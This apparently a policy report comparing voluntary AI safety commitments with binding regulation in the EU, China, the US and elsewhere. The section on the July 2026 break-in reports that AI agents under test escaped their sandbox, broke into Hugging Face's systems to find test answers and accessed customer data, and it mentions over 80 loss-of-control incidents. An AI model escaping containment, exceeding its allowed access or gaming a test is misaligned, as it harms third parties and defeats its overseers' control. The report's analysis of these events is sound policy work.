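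The US government prefers voluntary commitments from AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which calls for internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House called it "morally binding". No authority can enforce a moral obligation, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that officials have considered giving the commitments legal force.

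American officials still have power over AI companies, as their export controls on Anthropic's models showed. Export orders are binding and quick to issue, but they apply to particular products, whereas a general law sets requirements for every company in advance.

### One model under several sets of rules

These laws can treat the same model very differently. Suppose a Canadian company with annual revenue of $600 million trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and offers it as a chatbot around the world.

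In the EU, the model's training used three times the computing at which the law presumes systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents. In California and South Korea the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. The model reaches 30% of that, so the special duties for powerful models don't apply, though the company must still tell Korean users that they are dealing with AI. China's measures have no computing threshold, so the company would have to pass the security assessment before opening the chatbot to the Chinese public, however small the model was.

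If the company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train its next model, the model will pass the threshold in all three places that have one. California's full set of duties will apply because the company earns more than $500 million. The Forum's 30 recommendations from 2023 would apply equally to both models, and the company could ignore them for either one.

### Cooperation between states

Governments have started two kinds of international cooperation on AI, one of which produces knowledge and discussion. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Military AI is outside the panel's remit. The Assembly appointed the members in February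 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society, and the resolution scheduled its meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. All of them can speak, but only states vote in the Assembly, which set up the dialogue and decides its future. Neither body can make rules, inspect laboratories or fine companies.

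The other kind is a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan. States that ratify it must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply the treaty's obligations to public authorities, but for private companies they may take other measures instead. National security is exempt. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members.

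A conference of the parties will review how each country carries out the convention, which has no court of its own and no fines. The drafting was less open than the Council's usual work. Euractiv reported in January 2023 that negotiators, at the request of the United States, had moved the drafting into a group that excluded campaigners, though they could still comment in the wider meetings.

### How they compare

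The Forum and lawmakers often want the same things, such as testing before release, and the Forum is not against regulation. The two approaches differ in who has authority and what follows when a company does nothing:

| Question | The Forum's guidance | EU AI Act | China's AI measures | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Forum, with invited members and mainly corporate reviewers | Parliament and national ministers, with details left to the Commission | Ministries and the internet regulator | States |
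| Who is bound? | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts it | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | Companies that serve the public in China | States that ratify |
| What follows a breach? | Perhaps bad publicity | Orders, removal from the market, fines | Warnings, suspension of the service, fines under other laws | Review by the other parties |
| How fast can it change? | Weeks or months | Years for the whole law, months for some changes | Months | Years |
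| How far does it reach? | Wherever someone adopts it | The EU and foreign firms active there | China and foreign services offered there | Countries that ratify |
| How can the public contest it? | No formal way, though anyone may ignore it | Elections, complaints and courts | Comments on drafts, and court challenges to penalties | National parliaments, before ratification |

State regulation and the Forum's approach differ most in the consequences of a breach. A developer can ignore a Forum recommendation without breaking any law. When a procurement contract makes the recommendation binding, the obligation comes from the state.

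Maria Basso, who leads work on AI adoption at the Forum's Centre for AI Excellence, told Yicai in August that AI regulation can hardly assign responsibility along one clear line. She said the company that builds the technology, the organisation that uses it and the government that oversees them must share responsibility. The AI Act also divides responsibility, but it specifies each party's duties. For example, a shop that uses AI cameras to read customers' emotions must put up a notice, and the maker of a program that generates video must build in a hidden mark. Basso's description is fair, but a customer with a complaint needs to know which of the three is responsible.

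The Forum is generally faster than states. It published its 2023 recommendations about two months after the meeting that produced them, partly because nobody needs to fight over a text that imposes nothing on them. States can act quickly too. China took four months over its generative AI rules, but its regulator did not need a parliament's consent, and requiring that consent accounts for some of Europe's delay. The EU can also change a few things without a new law. For instance, the Commission may move the threshold of 10²⁵ operations unless Parliament or the national governments object.

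Guidance is also easier to correct. If the Forum recommends something useless, companies can stop doing it the next day. Companies in the EU were bound by the original staff training duty for almost 18 months before lawmakers softened it.

The Forum's reach is also an advantage. The steering committee of its AI alliance has both American and Chinese members, at a time when the United States has voted against even a UN scientific panel. A government needs a large market to make foreign developers obey its law. The EU has one, so its Act covers foreign companies whose AI produces results that people use in the EU. Rwanda has no comparable leverage, and its technology minister may learn more and have more influence through a seat on that committee than through a statute that an American company could avoid by leaving. But the committee cannot give Rwanda a remedy if the company later changes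 its mind.

The Forum is no longer alone in this work. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacks strong enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Dumfries House Principles came a few weeks later, and the process behind them was even closer to the Forum's method. King Charles invited the participants to a house in Scotland, the Ditchley Foundation drafted ten principles, and two months later companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed them, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Although a head of state invited the participants, the principles are not state-led regulation.

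A rule is hardest to contest when no one has formally adopted it. Anyone can complain to the EU's AI Office about a system it supervises, employees can report violations through a secure channel, and a fined company can go to the EU's courts. Ordinary citizens usually cannot sue directly to strike down an EU regulation and must persuade a national court to refer the question. Chinese companies can challenge a penalty in court, but judges cannot annul the ministry's measures. The Forum has no appeals procedure, which is reasonable for a publisher of advice. But if a minister copies that advice into a policy, the public may first hear of it after the decisions have been made. The ministry is then the right place to contest it, but people can do so only if the ministry discloses where the policy came from.

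### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The contrast between law and multistakeholder work is weaker in the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The AI Act requires a developer to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, for example, but does not specify how many tests are enough. Lawmakers left such details to a code of practice.

The AI Office invited anyone with an interest to take part, and about a thousand people and organisations joined in September 2024, including AI developers, companies that use their models, academics, authors' groups and campaigners. They worked in four groups, led by independent experts the Office selected. The experts wrote a draft, collected comments and revised it, three times. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, and the Commission and the member states' AI board judged it adequate three weeks later.

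The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Under it, they write a framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each, evaluate the model against that framework, often with outside evaluators, and send the AI Office a report when they release the model. After a serious incident, they have between 2 and 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm.

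Companies then chose whether to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Although Meta refused to sign the EU code, it still owes every duty in the Act and must show by other means that it complies. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the Office expects them to have signed the code or to have met its three chapters in another way. Signing the code changes how a company proves its compliance, though not its obligations, while signing a Forum document does not change a company's legal position.

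The drafting process was an unusually large consultation, in which independent experts wrote the code and public bodies assessed it. None of the thousand participants had a vote, so it was not multistakeholder governance in the strict sense of shared authority. Companies had more influence than other participants in one respect, since the code would have had little effect if all of them had refused to sign. But if the code had failed, the Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself. The companies were therefore negotiating over how to meet a duty that would still have applied if they had walked away.

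Supporters of the Forum can fairly say that the code bears out part of Schwab's argument. Officials did not know enough to write the tests alone, and bringing in developers and academics produced a usable text in about ten months. The critics' worries also partly came true. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the expert chairs while campaigners had less access. The developers' knowledge improved the code, but their privileged access probably made it more lenient. The public authority at the end of the process limited this effect.

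The EU used the same method for labelling AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed the labelling code when the rules took effect in August 2026.

### Technical standards

Standards bring private experts even further into state-led regulation. A standard is an agreed technical specification, such as a method for measuring how often a system fails. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European ("harmonised") standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat it as complying unless they can show otherwise. The code of practice gives companies no such presumption, though the Commission presents it as a comparable tool.

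Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, develop the AI standards at the Commission's request. Their working members are mostly engineers and other specialists, and the national standards bodies vote on the result. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the AI committee in January 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. European consumer groups and trade unions may take part but have no vote.

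The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and another in August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first harmonised standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, and the rest are still in preparation. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The parliament finished the law and then had to postpone it, partly because the experts had not finished the standards, whereas Schwab's argument implies that the state would be slow and industry's experts quick. The delay is not entirely the experts' fault, because the Commission made its request before the Act was final and nobody had measured some of these properties before.

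Standards also cross borders more easily than laws. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), each country's national body has one vote, and companies anywhere can adopt the resulting standards. ISO's standard for managing AI within an organisation, published in December 2023, is already in use in countries that have no AI law. Governments compete to shape these standards. China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, its market regulator said in November 2026. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 29 cover general matters such as data and security, and 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities and factories. Leading the work on a standard gives a country's companies a head start, even though other countries can vote against it.

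The public has little say in these standards and no vote on them. Standards bodies raise some of their money by selling their documents, so until recently people sometimes had to pay to read a text that the law relied on. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy safety, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them overrides the sellers' copyright. Someone who thinks a hiring program has treated them unfairly should therefore be able to read the standard its maker followed.

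## What voluntary commitments and binding rules have achieved

Supporters of voluntary commitments expect companies to keep promises they helped write, while supporters of regulation expect the law to change what companies do before harm occurs. Researchers have begun to check whether companies keep such promises, and the longest record comes from industries that had multistakeholder schemes well before AI companies made any promises.

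### Forty schemes before AI

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) sums up ten years of research by the non-profit, which began at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It covers 40 international schemes in which companies and campaigners jointly set standards on matters such as child labour and check whether members comply. The Forest Stewardship Council is one of them. More than 10,000 companies take part in such schemes, including 13 of the world's 20 largest by revenue.

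The researchers interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings and analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules. Most of their figures describe how the schemes work:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Do the people whom the scheme should protect sit on its governing body? | In 13% of schemes, and never as a majority |
| Does the scheme publish its monitoring reports? | About half of those that monitor members |
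| Can a victim complain to the scheme itself? | In 27 of the 40 |
| Does the scheme publish the outcomes of complaints? | 7 of those 27 |
| Has it recently measured its effect on the people it should protect? | 5 of the 20 oldest |

Suppose the owner of a certified farm withholds wages. Most schemes don't require surprise inspections, so the owner has time to prepare. A worker who wants to complain may find no procedure, or one that only an English speaker can follow, since just ten schemes explain their complaint procedures online in another language. If an auditor does find the abuse, the owner can dispute the finding for months or leave the scheme.

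MSI Integrity concluded that the schemes had failed as a way of holding companies to account. They did some good when members wanted to change but could do little otherwise. MSI Integrity still thought them useful for building trust and trying out ideas, but only alongside public regulation. It was more hopeful about schemes that workers design and that write the standards into contracts. Such contracts make the standards enforceable, much as a procurement contract does for the Forum's advice on buying AI.

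Bennett Freeman, who helped to found or run four of the best-known schemes, replied in the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*. He argues that their founders meant to supplement, not replace, governments that could not or would not act. He also points out that it is very hard to prove that a scheme prevented abuse, because an abuse that doesn't happen leaves no record. Freeman has a stake in the matter, but he also lists the schemes' faults, such as the absence of trade unions from the board of one that deals with workers' rights.

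MSI Integrity shows convincingly that most voluntary schemes lack the means to catch and punish members that don't want to comply. It has much less evidence on how this affected workers, and it reports that outside studies, mostly of farming and forestry, give mixed results. It also doesn't compare the schemes with the law in the countries where they operate. A weak scheme may still be better than nothing where the government never sends inspectors.

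### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their abilities and limits. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on research into social risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The wording of the promises evidently left a lot to judgement, since the two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. Random guessing would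 have produced about 50% agreement, because about half the answers were "yes". The whole team settled the disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple satisfied four. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell the models. The average score for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

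These scores measure what the companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so one that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero. Other scores are too generous, because the half of the companies that don't make AI that produces sound or images automatically passed the indicators on labelling such content. The paper's main criticism is therefore of the White House, which created no way to monitor the promises or tell the public about the results.

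### The Seoul promises of 2024

The commitments companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists later additions, bringing the total to 20. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to define the levels of risk the company considered intolerable. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those levels.

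Publishing a safety framework was the easiest part of the promise, and companies that published nothing broke it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) with a framework. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices. In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight companies that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

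The content of the 12 frameworks is weaker than their number suggests. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice that any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion:

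| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks against limits | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Nuclear power is a demanding standard for a young industry, as the paper acknowledges. But the right-hand column contains only things that at least one AI company has already promised, so the companies can't call them impractical. The gap is widest on who decides and who checks, where other industries offer many models to copy. Many frameworks also use the phrase "may consider" for steps such as pausing, which makes a breach nearly impossible to prove.

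The study scores documents, so it cannot show what happens inside the companies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework, and proposes that independent reviewers check.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the template for many of these frameworks. It set safeguards for each level of model ability. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to add stricter protection against misuse and theft. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

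Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. The thresholds were ambiguous, because tests could show neither that a model was safe nor that it was dangerous. The federal government had done little about AI safety. And some of the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to build alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told *Time* that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

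Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

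Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy led the company to develop filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons and to switch on its stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that such frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, but some went too far in concluding that no safety promise from an AI company is worth anything.

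The promise therefore worked while it was easy to keep, and Anthropic openly withdrew it before the stage at which keeping it might have become very difficult. The company revised the policy three more times by the end of May. The Forum recommends this kind of continual revision for rules, but a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing is hard. Anthropic's reason is serious, since a company that stops alone may only give the lead to a less careful rival. The same reason supports a rule that binds all the companies at once.

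According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Yet OpenAI did pause in 2026, deciding for itself when to stop and when to restart. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published that November, describes how it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

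### Outside evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

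Both companies went further than any law required. Six people inside a laboratory can also learn things that researchers can't learn from public documents, including whether the company follows its own framework. This is the best evidence so far that companies will do more voluntarily than a legislature would demand.

AI evaluators differ from bank examiners in one way, which is that a bank cannot turn its examiners away. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks for it. A law could remove that reason by giving evaluators a right of access, while leaving the rest of the arrangement as the companies designed it.

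### Binding rules in their first months

Existing law has sometimes changed an AI company's conduct quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

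Chinese officials vet chatbots before release and can remove AI products afterwards. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration ran a campaign against the misuse of AI and reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in its first phase. That is far more enforcement than any other government has reported, but the figure does not measure how much harm was prevented. Outsiders cannot check how many of the products were dangerous and how many were only politically unwelcome.

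The EU has enforced much less. Its AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit when its powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Its known actions towards developers in the first months were mostly requests for information, the usual first stage of an investigation, so it is not yet clear whether fines will follow.

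American companies, which can decline to sign voluntary commitments, have also challenged new laws in court. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to disclose what data they train on, arguing that it destroys trade secrets, as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports.

State officials have meanwhile sued under laws much older than AI. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, over harm it attributes to ChatGPT. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. By November at least eight states had sued. No court has yet ruled on the merits of those claims.

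### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking, AI agents escaped the isolated environment it had placed them in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Around 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Its own staff detected the intrusion and ended it days before OpenAI traced the attack to its test.

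The incident severely tested both kinds of governance. OpenAI had published a safety framework and signed the Seoul and White House commitments, but none of these prevented the attack. Afterward, OpenAI published a technical report and commissioned an independent one, though no American AI law required either.

The new AI laws did little better at first. KQED reports that California's law requires companies to report only critical safety incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a corporate blog post", according to Yicai. The Act largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market, which may complicate any case. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*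 (Euronews, 2026) treated the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as the first real test of the rules.

General law reached further. On 3 August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena, an order to hand over evidence, on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). California served its own on 30 September and sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

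California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about its safety. The suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls.

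The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests. If each incident were one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a false statement as a separate violation. If a million customers had read such a statement, the penalty could come to $2.5 billion for each defendant.

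OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's view that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by sending mainly public material and redacted messages. The court has not yet tested any of these claims.

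Two features of the case matter whatever the outcome. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, about a third of the number it gave to investigators who could compel an answer. The suit also treats the company's safety promises as statements to customers, which can be deceptive if false. A voluntary commitment may therefore have some legal force, since a state that can't make a company keep its promise may be able to punish it for making a false one. But cautious lawyers will now advise companies to promise less or to use vaguer wording, such as "may consider."

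### Why the comparison is hard

Companies that sign commitments differ from those that don't. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, against 45% for the next eight. The study suggests that the early signatories were probably already working in ways that fitted the promises. If so, signing mostly reflected their existing good behaviour. The same problem arises with laws, because a company that expects to comply easily has less reason to fight a bill or leave a market.

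Voluntary commitments and binding rules also influence each other, so the results can't be credited wholly to either. The companies intended their White House commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect, so they knew that regulation was possible. If they made a promise to head off a law, the prospect of that law was responsible for part of the promise's effect. California can fine a developer for breaking the framework that the developer itself published, so the state's law depends on what companies chose to write.

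Reported incidents are a misleading measure as well. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed models escaping from their tests. A ranking by known incidents would place those two last, behind any company that had not disclosed its own escapes.

Most AI laws are also too new to judge, since several took effect or became enforceable only in 2026. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found little evidence on whether mandatory or voluntary rules work better, and a year of enforcement hasn't settled the question.

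### What a fair test would look like

A fair test of voluntary commitments and binding rules would measure conduct rather than documents. Researchers could record what share of major models went through a complete outside evaluation before release, how long companies took to report incidents, and how often they delayed a release because of a safety result. Inspectors or embedded evaluators would have to supply the figures, since companies that disclose less look better in self-reports.

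The test would also need a comparison group. Suppose a new law covers some developers and not others, and the share of tested releases rises from 50% to 80% among the covered companies and from 40% to 60% among the rest. The covered group improved by 30 points and the others by 20, so the best estimate of the law's effect is 10 points. That could be too low if the others improved because they expected the law to reach them next. The difference could also be due to chance, because perhaps a dozen companies build the most powerful models, and in a group of 12 one company's change of policy moves the share by about eight points.

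Researchers can learn more about what a rule achieves by comparing companies' behavior before and after it takes effect than by comparing countries. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a rule made in Brussels also changes what customers in Nairobi get. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents starts in January 2027, when many of the same companies will already be working under California's 15-day deadline. Researchers could compare how quickly those companies report before and after that date.

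Voluntary commitments should be judged by whether companies keep them when doing so is hard. A promise to test a model is easy to keep when the test takes a week and the model passes. We learn more from what a company decides when the evaluators object and a competitor has just released something better. METR's six people at Anthropic may be the first outsiders able to see such a decision and write about it.
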